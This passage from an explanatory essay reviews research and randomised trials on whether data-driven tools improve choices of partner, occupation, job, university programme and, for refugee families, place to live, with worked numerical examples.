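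The earlier research was thin. *Predicting marital satisfaction using PREPARE* (Larsen and Olson, 1989) describes one study that had only 21 couples left at its last follow-up. That study had suggested that the quality of a couple's communication could predict later trouble. When the same researchers tried to repeat the result with 18 couples, only the couples' initial satisfaction predicted their satisfaction a year later.

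Even an accurate inventory would not settle whether an engaged couple should marry. Suppose it predicted a 40% chance of divorce. The couple would need to compare that with their prospects if they stayed single, waited a year or met other people, and each of them would probably carry some of the same risk into the next relationship. If they learned that they fight badly, they might also be able to improve. The Gottman Institute itself answers "No!" when asked whether couples at high risk should break up, and advises them to change how they behave. That advice needs support from a randomised trial, however accurate the forecast is.

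### What lovers and their roommates know

People in a relationship know far more about it than any questionnaire can capture, but they also have more reason to fool themselves. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students who were dating someone predicted how long the relationship would last, as did their roommates and parents. The students were the most confident and optimistic, but their predictions were less accurate than those of their roommates and parents.

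Yet the students had useful knowledge, because their ratings of the relationship's quality were a better guide to whether it would survive than their parents' or roommates' ratings. This fits what Joel and colleagues later found in the 43 data sets. The students seem to have noticed the problems but ignored them when they made a forecast. Dawes drew a similar lesson from doctors who coded biopsies well but combined the results badly. A rule that used only the students' own ratings might therefore have been more accurate than their forecasts.

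In a 2013 study of newlyweds, James McNulty and his colleagues briefly showed each person a photograph of their spouse, then asked them to sort words as positive or negative as quickly as possible. People with warm automatic feelings toward their spouse should sort the positive words faster after seeing the photograph. These reactions predicted changes in marital satisfaction over the next four years, but what the newlyweds said about their marriages did not.

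This is some of the best evidence for gut feeling in love, and it concerns the kind of change that Joel and colleagues could not predict. They relied almost entirely on self-reports and suggested that other kinds of measurement might do better. But the newlyweds' gut feelings didn't help them make better forecasts, apparently because they couldn't report those feelings. Researchers needed a timed computer task and a statistical analysis to extract the information, so the successful forecast was itself statistical. A bride who feels uneasy the night before her wedding can't tell whether she is sensing the same thing or is just nervous. The result also comes from people who had already married, and it would need to hold up in other samples before anybody used such a task to choose a spouse.

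### What matching services can know

According to Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, some dating companies promise customers people they will "click" with, and others, such as eHarmony, promise long-term compatibility. They wrote that no independent scientists had tested these claims. They drew on a 2012 review of online dating, by Finkel, Eastwick and three other psychologists, which argued that the strongest predictors of a relationship's success can't be measured until two people have met. For instance, a website can't record in advance how a couple will handle a bad week.

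The simplest matching method is to ask customers what they want in a partner and find someone who fits. The largest test of this idea is *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024). In 43 countries, 10,358 people rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner. They then rated their actual partner, or a potential partner if they were single, on the same traits and reported their romantic feelings for that person.

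Matching a participant's individual wishes had only a small effect on how much they liked a partner. The correlation between how closely a partner fit the participant's ideal and how much the participant liked them was 0.37, but this mostly shows that people like partners with popular traits, such as being kind, honest and funny. Subtracting the average rating for each trait, which left only what was distinctive about each participant's wishes and each partner, reduced the correlation to 0.19. When the researchers also allowed for how closely the partner resembled the *average* person's ideal, the effect of matching individual wishes was 0.11.

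Eastwick and colleagues estimate that matching on all 35 traits may explain 2% to 4% of compatibility. For single traits, the effect averaged 0.04, so small that a study would need about 4,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It was largest for religiousness, at 0.13. Some people want a devout partner and others would rather avoid one, but people aren't divided this way over kindness. A service that filters on such differences is likely to do more good than one that asks customers how much they value a sense of humour.

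Even 2% to 4% may overstate how well the method works, because participants described their own partners, and people in love tend to see what they hoped for. A dating service would have only each customer's self-description. The researchers expect the effect to be smaller when partners describe themselves, and they suggest 0.10 instead of 0.19 as a cautious guess for the correlation.

A smaller part of the project comes closer to a dating service's task. Some participants stated their ideals about three and a half months before they rated anyone. Matching still had an effect of 0.24 among those who had been single and then found a partner, but the effect was 0.01 among those who were still single and rated a potential partner. Perhaps rejection had changed what the single people wanted, or perhaps ideals affect how people see someone only when the ideals are fresh in mind. Either way, the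 stated ideals of people who remained single did not predict whom they liked, and such people are a dating service's main customers.

People also misjudge what attracts them. Being "a good lover" had the strongest link to romantic feelings of the 35 traits but ranked only 12th in what people said they wanted, while patience and being a good listener mattered less than people had claimed. Women said earning potential was much more important to them than men did, but its link to their feelings was almost the same, 0.28 for heterosexual women and 0.27 for heterosexual men. An algorithm could learn what attracts its users by tracking whom they pursue instead of asking them. But that would make it better at predicting whom they desire, which they already know. It is harder to predict whom they will be glad to have married.

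Tokyo's metropolitan government launched a dating app in 2024, and the Marriage Pact, which Stanford students started, uses a questionnaire to assign each participant one match. The number of couples who meet through such schemes doesn't show that the matching works, because people who sign up want a partner, and some of them would have got along with anyone suitable. A fair test would match some users with the person the algorithm ranks highest for them and others with a random person of suitable age and location, without telling them which they got. Researchers could then compare how many pairs in each group were still together and happy some years later.

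### A larger pool or a better pick?

A dating service can help by introducing people who would otherwise never have met and by choosing among them. The introductions can help even if the service doesn't predict compatibility. Suppose a woman would want a second date with one man in five, one man in five would want one with her, and her interest is unrelated to theirs. Then only one meeting in 25 will lead to a second date that both want. If she meets three new men a year, she could wait a long time, so an app that introduced her to more men would help her even if it had no algorithm.

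We can calculate the gain from better picking as we did for the nurse's job offers. Suppose the woman's happiness would vary across possible partners with a standard deviation of 1 point out of 10, and her own judgment after a few dates with each man has a validity of 0.3, which may be generous. Picking the man she likes best then gains her 0.35 points when choosing among five men and 0.46 among ten, the same as for the nurse.

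Suppose she also uses an algorithm with a validity of 0.1, which is higher than the speed-dating models achieved in predicting one person's particular desire for another. If it chooses the five men from a pool of 50, they will be about 0.17 points better for her on average than five random ones, which raises her total gain from 0.35 to 0.52. That is slightly more than she would gain by dating ten men without the algorithm, and it takes half the time. If the pool has only six men, the same algorithm adds just 0.03 points. A weak algorithm is therefore worth having only when there are many people to choose from, and one with a validity of zero adds nothing however large the pool is.

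These figures assume the same conditions as for the job offers, and also that she gives each man a fair chance, which may be hard on an app that can always show her another profile.

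## Does data-based advice improve choices of study and work?

People can learn more about a job from an advert than about a marriage from a dating profile, because the advert lists the pay, hours, location and required skills. Employment registers record who got a job and how long they kept it, but not whether they liked the work, so psychologists have tried to predict that from people's interests.

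### Can a good match be measured?

People taking career tests rate how much they would enjoy activities such as repairing machines, teaching or keeping accounts. Some tests measure "interest fit" by how closely a person's answers resemble those of people who already work in an occupation.

How well a job fits a person's interests matters less for satisfaction than career guides assume. A 2020 meta-analysis led by the psychologists Hoff and Song found that people who are more interested in their jobs tend to be only slightly more satisfied, according to the University of Houston's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*. If "slightly" means a correlation of 0.2, then by Dunlap's formula the more interested of two workers would also be the more satisfied in about 56 out of 100 pairs.

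A correlation that low could still help someone choose. If general cheerfulness and fit vary as they did in the earlier nurse example, a correlation of 0.2 across people corresponds to about 0.36 across one person's options. Someone who took the best-fitting of five occupations would then gain about 0.42 points out of 10 over someone who picked one at random.

But few people pick an occupation at random. A student who hates keeping accounts already knows it, and her answers are the test's only source for this. The test's advantage over her own judgment must come mainly from the information it adds about occupations, including some she has never considered. Part of the correlation may also arise because people grow interested in work that is going well.

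How researchers measure fit also affects the result. QIC-WD's *Career Interests* reports that scales matching a person's interests to the job predict satisfaction better than other measures. *Misfit matters* argues that earlier studies rarely distinguished between a job that offers too much of an activity and one that offers too little. A nurse who wants to do some research may mind getting none more than getting slightly too much, but a simple distance measure scores both as equally bad.

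Interest fit seems to be a better guide to how well people will do a job. In *Vocational Interests and Performance*, Nye, Su and colleagues collected about 568 correlations from 60 studies. They found that interests predict performance and persistence, at work and in education, and that the fit between person and environment predicts performance better than interests alone. How strongly fit predicts performance is disputed, however. *Interest congruence and performance* notes that this meta-analysis and another from about the same time reached different results for fit.

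Hoff concludes that interest tests are more useful for finding work people will be good at and paid more for than for finding work they will enjoy. So a school leaver who takes one to find out what work will make her happy may be using it for the wrong purpose.

### How a recommender scores a vacancy

Someone who has settled on an occupation still has to find a job in it. A job recommender scores each vacancy for a particular person and shows her the highest-scoring ones. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) built several recommenders with France's public employment service and compared them in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*.

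The simplest is a points formula modelled on the service's own. It compares what a job seeker says about herself and the job she wants with what the vacancy requires and offers. The formula scores each item from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match), multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up. Occupation and skills have a weight of 0.332 each, travel distance 0.1 and minimum pay 0.066. Qualifications, hours, languages, experience, a driving licence and the type of contract share the remaining weight of roughly 0.17.

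Suppose a nurse is shown two vacancies near her home. A nursing post that uses all her skills but pays less than her minimum scores about 0.93. A job advising patients at an insurance company, which uses half her skills and meets all her other conditions, scores 0.50. The formula ranks the nursing post higher even if she is looking for work because she is tired of nursing.

Another recommender is a neural network trained on 75,744 past hires. Training raises the score of the job each person got and lowers the scores of jobs they didn't get. The network uses facts that the points formula ignores, such as the job seeker's age, the text of the advert and the number of people who have already applied. On average, the vacancy that the network ranked first came 2,027th under the points formula.

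Bied and colleagues treat the points as a sign of how much a person would like a job, and the network's score as a sign of whether she could get it. A good recommendation needs both. In their model, a job seeker applies only if the job is good enough to justify the effort of applying and the pain of rejection. If her chance of success is 2%, she will need 50 applications on average to get one such job, compared with ten if her chance is 10%. So the lower her chance, the better a job has to be to be worth applying for.

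From this they derive the value of showing her a vacancy. If *a* is the chance that she applies and *p* is her chance of getting the job if she does, then, under their assumptions about how tastes vary,

value = p × −ln(1 − a),

up to a constant. The invented figures below, with the value multiplied by 100, show how the target changes the recommendation.

| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance of success if she applies | Chance she applies and gets it | Value |
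|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 0.80% | 1.0 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2.00% | 2.2 |
| C | 5% | 41% | 2.05% | 2.1 |

A program that predicts applications would put A first, although she would almost certainly be turned down. A program that predicts hires would put C first, a job she could easily get but probably doesn't want much. Neither would put B first, although it is worth the most to her. A program that predicts clicks would serve her even less well, because a click takes almost no effort and may reflect only curiosity about an unusual job title.

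### Clicks, applications and hires

Bied and colleagues tested their recommenders in two randomised trials, with 18,947 job seekers in March 2022 and 30,973 in June 2023. Each person received a list of ten vacancies chosen by a randomly assigned program. In the 2022 trial, people clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen by the points formula. Combining the formula with the network raised this rate by 0.64 percentage points, and people rated the vacancies from this combination highest.

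For the later trial, the researchers trained one program to predict applications. They then added its forecasts and the items from the points formula to the network that predicted hires. Both programs led to about twice as many applications as the points formula.

The five alternatives to the points formula did not clearly lead to more hires. With the formula, about 0.4 recommended vacancies per thousand ended in a hire. One alternative, which combined the improved network with the points formula, had about three times that rate, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. With five comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong roughly 40% of the time.

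The researchers also estimated the value of each list from their model. The improved network came close to the best possible ranking. Aiming at the wrong target reduced the value only modestly, because people apply for so few of the vacancies they see. When *a* is small, −ln(1 − a) is almost equal to *a*, so the value of a vacancy is nearly equal to the chance of a hire.

These trials can't show whether recommendations beat searching alone, because every participant received a list. The model also treats the job seeker's own view of a job as correct. If she applies eagerly for posts that will make her miserable, the program will count those posts as valuable. It may save her from wasting applications, but it doesn't correct her mistakes in predicting how a job will make her feel.

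### Do recommendations lead to jobs?

Other trials have compared recommendations with ordinary job search. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Belot, Kircher and Muller tested whether people would do better if they looked beyond their usual occupation. They recruited 300 job seekers from Job Centres in Edinburgh and asked them to search for real jobs in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks, according to What Works Growth's *How to evaluate employment training*. After three weeks, half of them began to see suggestions of other occupations. The suggestions came from two rules, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Providing low-cost labor market information to assist jobseekers*. One used records of people's moves between occupations, and the other used a database of occupations that require similar skills.

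The suggestions led people to consider a wider range of jobs and get more interviews, especially if they had been unemployed for longer. The average wage of the jobs they interviewed for did not change much. What Works Growth adds that the estimated effect on finding a job was negative but not statistically significant. So many people had dropped out by then that the trial could have missed a meaningful effect in either direction.

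Belot, Kircher and Muller then ran a trial with long-term unemployed people across the UK. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* reports positive effects on finding a stable job and on reaching an earnings threshold, the outcomes they had chosen in advance. The effects were significant among people who had searched on the site at least once. Leaving out the others seems reasonable here, though it would normally be suspicious. The site fed its suggestions into people's searches, so those who never searched could hardly have benefited.

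The French website Bob Emploi did not help people find work. As its evaluators explain on VoxEU, the site suggests occupations and places to try, helps people plan their search, and sends reminders and encouraging messages, but has no job listings. In *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues randomly encouraged 56.3% of 212,277 people to use it. Users adopted some of its tips. But *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, 2022) reports no effect over the next 18 months on the range of occupations or places people considered, their well-being, or any measure of employment.

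Naming particular employers worked slightly better. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with about 800,000 French job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. The program directed people to firms that were likely to be hiring. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm, but people sent those firms only a few more applications. The rate of finding short-term contracts rose by 1%. If 20 in every 100 people would have found such a contract anyway, that is one extra contract for every 500 people.

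*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a test of a recommender on Sweden's largest online job board. The recommender suggested jobs that had attracted people with similar click histories, a method called collaborative filtering. People who received its suggestions clicked on and applied for more of the recommended jobs. A later version of the paper, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports that their employment was 0.6% higher. Recommendations based on clicks can therefore help people find work, even though clicks are a poor measure of what a job is worth to someone.

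Gains of this size can justify an automated service that costs almost nothing per person. But they are averages that include everyone who ignored the advice, so they don't measure how much a job seeker would gain by following it.

The best advice may also depend on who receives it. In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) gave some of their roughly 1,250 participants suggestions based on previous jobs and others suggestions based on a skills test. Both kinds tended to help people find work. Suggestions based on the test were particularly helpful for people with little experience whose last job had suited them badly. This makes sense, since unsuitable past work is a poor basis for suggesting the next job. In an earlier version of the paper, Bächli and colleagues wrote that suggestions based on experience may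 have slowed down people with little experience but a well-matched last job. But a trial of this size has little power to compare such small groups, so the pattern needs testing on new people.

### When many people get the same tip

Job tips can also crowd people into the same openings, as in the earlier example of nurses and clinics. Suppose 20 people in a town apply for 10 care assistant jobs, and 40 apply for 8 shop jobs. If everyone is equally qualified and applies for only one job, care applicants have a 50% chance of being hired and shop applicants have a 20% chance.

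An adviser tells five of the shop applicants to try care work. Their chance of getting a job doubles to 40%, so the advice would look successful in a trial that compared them with the other shop applicants. Yet the town still fills 18 jobs. The original care applicants' chance falls from 50% to 40%, so together they get two fewer jobs. If the adviser sends all 40 shop applicants to care work, their chance will be 17%, down from the 20% they started with, and the shops will have no applicants.

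To measure this kind of crowding, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, randomised both the share of job seekers in each region who would get advice and which individuals would get it. The advice came through an online dashboard that showed vacancy information and suggested occupations. In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%, a far larger effect than in the French and Swedish trials.

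Where more people received the advice, Altmann and colleagues found substantial negative effects on other advised job seekers, who were competing for similar vacancies. In *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues warn that expanding a personalised service may change how well it works. A job seeker therefore has more reason to follow a suggestion that few others have received, but she usually can't tell how many have.

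Programs can be designed to reduce crowding. Behaghel's program chose its recommendations to maximise total employment, instead of finding the best firm for each person separately. Bied and colleagues ignored crowding in their trials but note that a program could limit how often it recommends the same vacancy. Some people would then see a job slightly worse for them on paper but easier to get.

### Warning applicants about their chances

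Applicants to schools and universities also compete for limited places, and many misjudge their chances. In Chile, most selective universities use a central system. Students list programmes in order of preference, and the system gives each student the highest choice for which her score is good enough. A student who overestimates her chances may list only programmes that will reject her and end up with no place, while one who underestimates them may leave out a programme that would have accepted her.

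Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, surveyed students who had not filled every space on their application lists. Of 10,390 students, 31% had left out the programme they most wanted. For most of them this made no difference because they had no chance of getting in, but about 8% did have a chance. These figures cover only one programme per student, so the true number of mistakes is probably higher.

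Warnings can help applicants avoid ending up without a school place. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues studied school applicants in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (2021). Of those warned that they were likely to end up without a place, 22% added more schools to their lists, which reduced their risk by 58%. If the applicants who added schools started with the same risk as the others, the average reduction across everyone warned was about 13%.

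The warnings also led to children enrolling at better schools, as measured by how much a school raises its pupils' test scores. The improvement was 0.10 standard deviations, which is a forecast of how much more the children would learn, based on how earlier pupils did.

Larroucau and colleagues ran a trial with university applicants during the 2022 admissions. They made a personal web page for each student who applied in the first two days of the five-day application period, and their analysis included 29,905 of the students who opened their pages. Every page gave general information about the programmes on the student's list. Some also showed the scores that past applicants had needed, and others showed those scores and added alerts. A red alert marked any programme where the student's chance of admission was below 1%. Students with less than a 99% chance of getting any place saw advice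 to add safer programmes, and those almost certain to get their first choice saw a suggestion to aim higher.

The government then offered similar pages nationwide in 2023, which left no untreated group for comparison. The researchers instead sent WhatsApp messages to randomly chosen students, urging them to open their pages. The estimates apply only to students whose behaviour the message changed, just as Levitt's apply only to people whose behaviour the coin toss changed.

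| Outcome | 2022, without information on chances | 2022, effect of scores and alerts | 2023, without a message | 2023, effect of opening the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their list | 13.5% | +1.4 points | 23.2% | +11.8 points |
| Got a place, among those whose first list would have failed | 2.8% | +1.2 points | 6.0% | +3.5 points |
| Got a higher choice, among those who already had a place | 3.3% | +0.6 points | 6.8% | +3.6 points |
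| Gained in either way and enrolled | – | – | 4.9% | +3.1 points |
| Gained in either way and stayed for two years | 2.1% | +0.7 points | – | – |

The 2022 gains in getting a place or a higher-ranked choice had p-values of about 0.1 after correction for the number of comparisons, so they could be due to chance. The larger effects in 2023 make that explanation less likely. The 2023 effects may be larger partly because Chile had just changed its scoring scale, which made old admission scores useless as a guide. The new pages showed the scores needed so far that year for every programme in the country.

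Seeing past scores alone prompted as many students to change their lists in 2022, but it did not clearly improve their results. Perhaps students need to be told to add a safer programme, not just shown a number, though the difference between the two versions is uncertain. The alerts did little to make students' beliefs more accurate. Students at risk of getting no place misjudged their chances by an average of about 42 percentage points with the alerts, compared with 46 without them. So the alerts may have worked partly by telling students what to do.

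Crowding was less of a problem than in the job trials. A fifth of the system's 147,056 places were still empty at the end of the process, and the students who gained from the pages went to 910 different programmes. Even so, when Larroucau and colleagues simulated giving the alerts to every early applicant, the share of students who went from having no place to having one rose by 0.54 points, less than half the effect in the trial.

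### What became of the students

The two-year result is encouraging because a place that a student soon gives up is worth little. The alerts increased the number of students who got a better place and kept it, but this doesn't mean that those students were more likely to stay than others in the same programmes.

The students' actual earnings are not yet known, so Larroucau and colleagues used the incomes of earlier graduates to predict what the students would earn 13 years after leaving school. Opening the page in 2023 raised predicted income by about $87 a year. Among students whose placement changed, the figure was $1,937, but the researchers do not treat it as a causal estimate, because the page affected whose placement changed. They found no sign that students had moved to more expensive programmes. The system cost $20,000 to $50,000 to build, so even a small gain per student would repay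 that many times over.

### Options, beliefs and occupations

Data-based advice seems to have improved choices most by correcting, or at least overriding, mistaken beliefs about admission. This task suits an algorithm unusually well because admission depends largely on scores that the system already holds, and the student has already said which programmes she wants. The algorithm only has to add her chance of getting in, which she can't easily work out herself.

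Job recommenders have helped people find options they would have missed. There is reasonably good evidence that this leads to work, but most of the average gains are small, and some of the jobs might otherwise have gone to other applicants.

The evidence is weakest for choosing the occupation itself. One version of the Chilean page recommended four subjects to each student, based on her scores and her list, and showed the employment rates and wages of graduates in those subjects. Many students seemed to lack such information, since about 45% said they knew nothing about expected earnings in a randomly chosen programme similar to their choices. Yet students who saw the recommendations did no better at getting places than those who saw only general information. The trial was not a strong test of recommending subjects, because the education ministry barred the page from naming particular programmes,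 and admission results don't measure whether a student picked a subject that suits her.

The job trials mostly measured whether people found work and what it paid. A nurse can use such programs to see which clinics might hire her, but whether she should leave nursing depends on how satisfied she would be afterward. Levitt's coin-toss study tested how quitting a job affects happiness, but its estimate was too unstable to rely on, and it didn't examine which occupation to enter next.

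## Can an algorithm choose a better place to live?

Job recommenders mostly suggest vacancies within reach of where someone already lives, but where people live also affects which jobs they can get. Selection effects make it hard to learn how an area affects people by studying those who chose to live there. In many countries, however, an official decides where a newly arrived refugee family will live, and researchers can follow what happens to the family.

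*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm for making these placements, later developed into a tool called GeoMatch. It uses the fact that a place can suit some people better than others. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French improves African refugees' chances of finding work more in French-speaking cantons (regions) than in German-speaking ones.

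### Predict, combine, assign

The algorithm starts by predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in every possible location. For each location, the researchers train a separate model on refugees who went there, using facts such as age, gender, country of origin and language skills. They then apply all the models to each new arrival.

Because families stay together, the next step combines the predictions for the adults in a family. The 2018 version calculates the chance that at least one of them finds work:

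family's chance = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

where a₁ and a₂ are the adults' individual chances. If one parent has a 30% chance in a town and the other has 20%, the chance that neither finds work is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the family's chance is 44%. This assumes that the two chances are independent, which may be wrong if one parent has to look after the children whenever the other works.

Finally, the algorithm assigns families to locations to maximize the average chance that a family has someone in work, without sending any location more families than it can take. Suppose three families arrive and three towns have room for one family each. The invented figures show each family's chance in each town.

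| | Northport | Midvale | Southgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50% | 44% | 20% |
| Family B | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Family C | 40% | 35% | 30% |

Northport is the best town for all three families. Of the six possible assignments, the best puts A in Midvale, B in Northport and C in Southgate, for an average of 44.7%. Drawing lots would average 37.1%. The improvement comes entirely from matching, since each town receives one family either way.

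Family C, however, ends up in its worst town, Southgate, where its chance is 30%, compared with an average of 35% if families were assigned to towns at random. The algorithm sends C there because C loses less by going to Southgate than the other families would. Its recommendations are therefore for a government placing all the families, which is different from recommending where each family should go.

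### Gains on paper

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues tested the algorithm on 919 working-age refugees who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family or other ties that determined their placement. Of these refugees, 34% had work 90 days after arrival, and the researchers estimated that the algorithm's assignments would have raised this to 48%. For 888 people who received protection in Switzerland after arriving in 2013, they estimated that the employment rate in the third year would have risen from 15% to 26%. The algorithm assigned each location as many cases as it had actually received.

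These gains came from a backtest, which re-runs past decisions with a new rule. The researchers trained the models on earlier arrivals, reassigned later arrivals to towns only on paper, and used the same models' forecasts to estimate how those people would have fared.

The backtest assumes that officials did not place people according to unrecorded facts that affect employment. That seems reasonable, because American officials placed refugees without interviewing them and Switzerland placed them at random, in proportion to each canton's population. The backtest also assumes that a refugee's chance of employment doesn't depend on who else goes to the same town.

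The forecasts must also be accurate for the towns the algorithm picks, not only on average. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of work in each of ten towns, but the model's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Like the top score among the nurse's job offers, the highest of the ten estimates will be too high, by about 7.7 points on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The backtest will therefore show an employment rate of nearly 38%, an apparent gain of about a quarter, although every town is equally good.

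In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugees who resembled those in the American data, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise expected employment. The 2018 method still estimated gains of around 60%, so a backtest can show large gains when there are none, though this doesn't prove that the gains estimated from the real data were false. They also proved that checking the assignments with a second model, trained on separate data, doesn't always help, because both models can make the same errors.

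A safer check uses only the refugees whom officials happened to send to the town the algorithm would have picked. It replaces the forecasts with these refugees' actual outcomes and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be sent there. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied this method and variants of it to the original American assignments. They estimated gains of 10 to 21 percentage points, compared with 13 from the models' own forecasts. But few refugees had gone to the recommended town, so the estimates are imprecise. The simplest version gave a gain of 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 29. With newer models and all the agency's placements from 2016, the same version gave 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 16. The results offer some reassurance, but the true gain could have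 been much smaller than the 2018 estimate.

### The Swiss trial

A randomised trial has since provided better evidence. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration randomly split refugee cases (families or single people) into two groups. For one group, GeoMatch recommended a canton; for the other, the recommended canton was drawn at random from those with places left. Placement officers saw one recommendation per case and could overrule it, but didn't know which method had produced it. They followed about 97% of the recommendations in both groups.

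The two groups had identical but separate quotas for each canton and for the main nationalities. GeoMatch therefore couldn't improve its results by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 2,000 cases.

| Outcome over three years | Random canton | Effect of GeoMatch, in points | 95% confidence interval |
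|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Share of months in work, placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Any adult worked at all | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |
| Any adult kept one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
| Any adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |

The researchers had chosen the share of months in work as their main outcome in advance, and the confidence interval for the gain only just excludes zero. The gain amounts to about three extra weeks of work per adult over three years. That is small for a refugee, but the tool costs very little to run. Bansak and colleagues estimate that using it saved the government a net 1,300 Swiss francs or so per adult placed, excluding development costs.

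The effect was larger for people placed in 2022 and 2023, and close to zero for those placed earlier. The pandemic is a plausible explanation. The early models were trained on labour market data from before the pandemic, which then closed many of the restaurants and hotels where refugees find their first jobs. During those years, the cantons GeoMatch ranked highest did no better than those it ranked slightly lower. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison between years, and the evidence for a difference is only moderate.

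For individual adults, employment after 36 months rose by 4.6 percentage points, less than half the 11-point gain estimated for the third year in the 2018 backtest. The winner's curse may explain part of the shortfall. The trial was also more restrictive than the backtest, because nationality quotas limited how far GeoMatch could match refugees to cantons where people spoke their language or where there was an established community from their country. The tool also had no information on education or previous work, and it had to place each case before later ones arrived.

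As in the trials of job recommendations, people in the two groups could compete for the same jobs, which would make the gain look too large. But this effect was probably small, because the 2,000 cases were spread over 26 cantons and more than three years.

According to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, agencies have also piloted GeoMatch in the Netherlands, Canada and the United States, where Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service began using it to recommend placements in 2023. The Swiss study appears to be the only randomised trial so far, so how much the tool helps elsewhere is still unclear.

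### Why placement suits an algorithm

The trial compared GeoMatch with a weak alternative. Swiss placement is close to a lottery, because it takes no account of where a refugee is likely to find work. The trial doesn't show that GeoMatch would choose better than an officer who interviewed each family, or than the families themselves.

The near-random placement also avoided selection effects, and Swiss registers recorded each refugee's employment for years afterwards. The migration office had chosen a single outcome, the share of months in work, so nobody had to weigh a job against a garden or a shorter commute.

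The main weakness is that the algorithm ignores whether people like their work, have friends nearby or feel safe, and the records used in the trial don't include wages. Few refugees in the trial left their assigned canton, but this doesn't show that they were content, because the law restricts such moves. Swiss officials generally consider a refugee's own wishes only in special cases, such as close family ties or health needs.

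### Adding the family's wishes

The 2018 paper suggested that if a government collected data on where refugees want to live, it could maximise a weighted average of their preferences and their predicted success. But a family might then gain by exaggerating how much it wanted a particular town.

A later version avoids this. The government sets a minimum for the average chance of employment, and the families choose in turn. Each gets its favourite among the towns still available, as long as the remaining families can be placed so that the average stays above the minimum. A family can't gain by lying about its preferences, because its answer doesn't affect which towns it can choose from.

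Suppose family A chooses first and wants to live in Southgate, where it has cousins. If the minimum average is 38%, A can go there, because sending B to Northport and C to Midvale still gives an average of 38.3%. If the minimum is 40%, only the original assignment qualifies, so no family has a choice. Setting the minimum is therefore a political decision about how much predicted employment to give up to meet families' preferences.

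In this example, granting A's wish lowers A's predicted chance of work from 44% to 20%. A may think living near relatives is worth the lower chance, or may expect the cousins to help find a job, and the model has no record of such help. The government may object that A will need more public support. Better forecasts could settle part of this disagreement, but not how much living near relatives should count.

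### Helping families reach better neighbourhoods

A programme in and around Seattle let families choose for themselves where to live. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised trials with 712 low-income families in total. All had a child under 15 and were receiving housing vouchers, which pay part of the rent.

The researchers rated neighbourhoods using tax records of people born between 1978 and 1983. For each small area, they estimated how much children from low-income families earned at around age 35. They labelled roughly the top third of areas "high-opportunity", with adjustments to reflect recent school test scores and to make the areas contiguous. Unlike GeoMatch's predictions, the ratings did not vary with a family's characteristics.

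Differences in children's later incomes could reflect the kinds of families who live in each area. Bergman and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that about two-thirds of the variation between areas is caused by where children grow up. Some of that evidence comes from an experiment in the 1990s that randomly offered families vouchers they could use only in low-poverty areas. Even so, the ratings describe neighbourhoods as they were decades ago, and a school or an employer may have closed since.

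In the first trial, half of the families received the usual briefing on how to use a voucher. The others also got help from "navigators", who spent an average of about six hours with each family. They explained which areas had high ratings, helped with applications and poor credit histories, and approached landlords. The programme also paid an average of about $1,060 per family towards deposits and fees. Families could still use their vouchers anywhere in the housing authority's area. Of the families who got the extra help, 53.2% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% of those who did not.

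The second trial tested which parts of the programme mattered. Giving families information about the areas and money to move there raised the share who did so by 8.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A reduced version of the navigators' personal help raised it by 13.8 points, and the full programme by 40.8 points. Information and money therefore account for roughly a fifth of the full effect, and the ratings alone presumably for less, although the trial was too small to give a precise split. The ratings determined which areas the navigators encouraged, but most families needed the navigators' help to move there.

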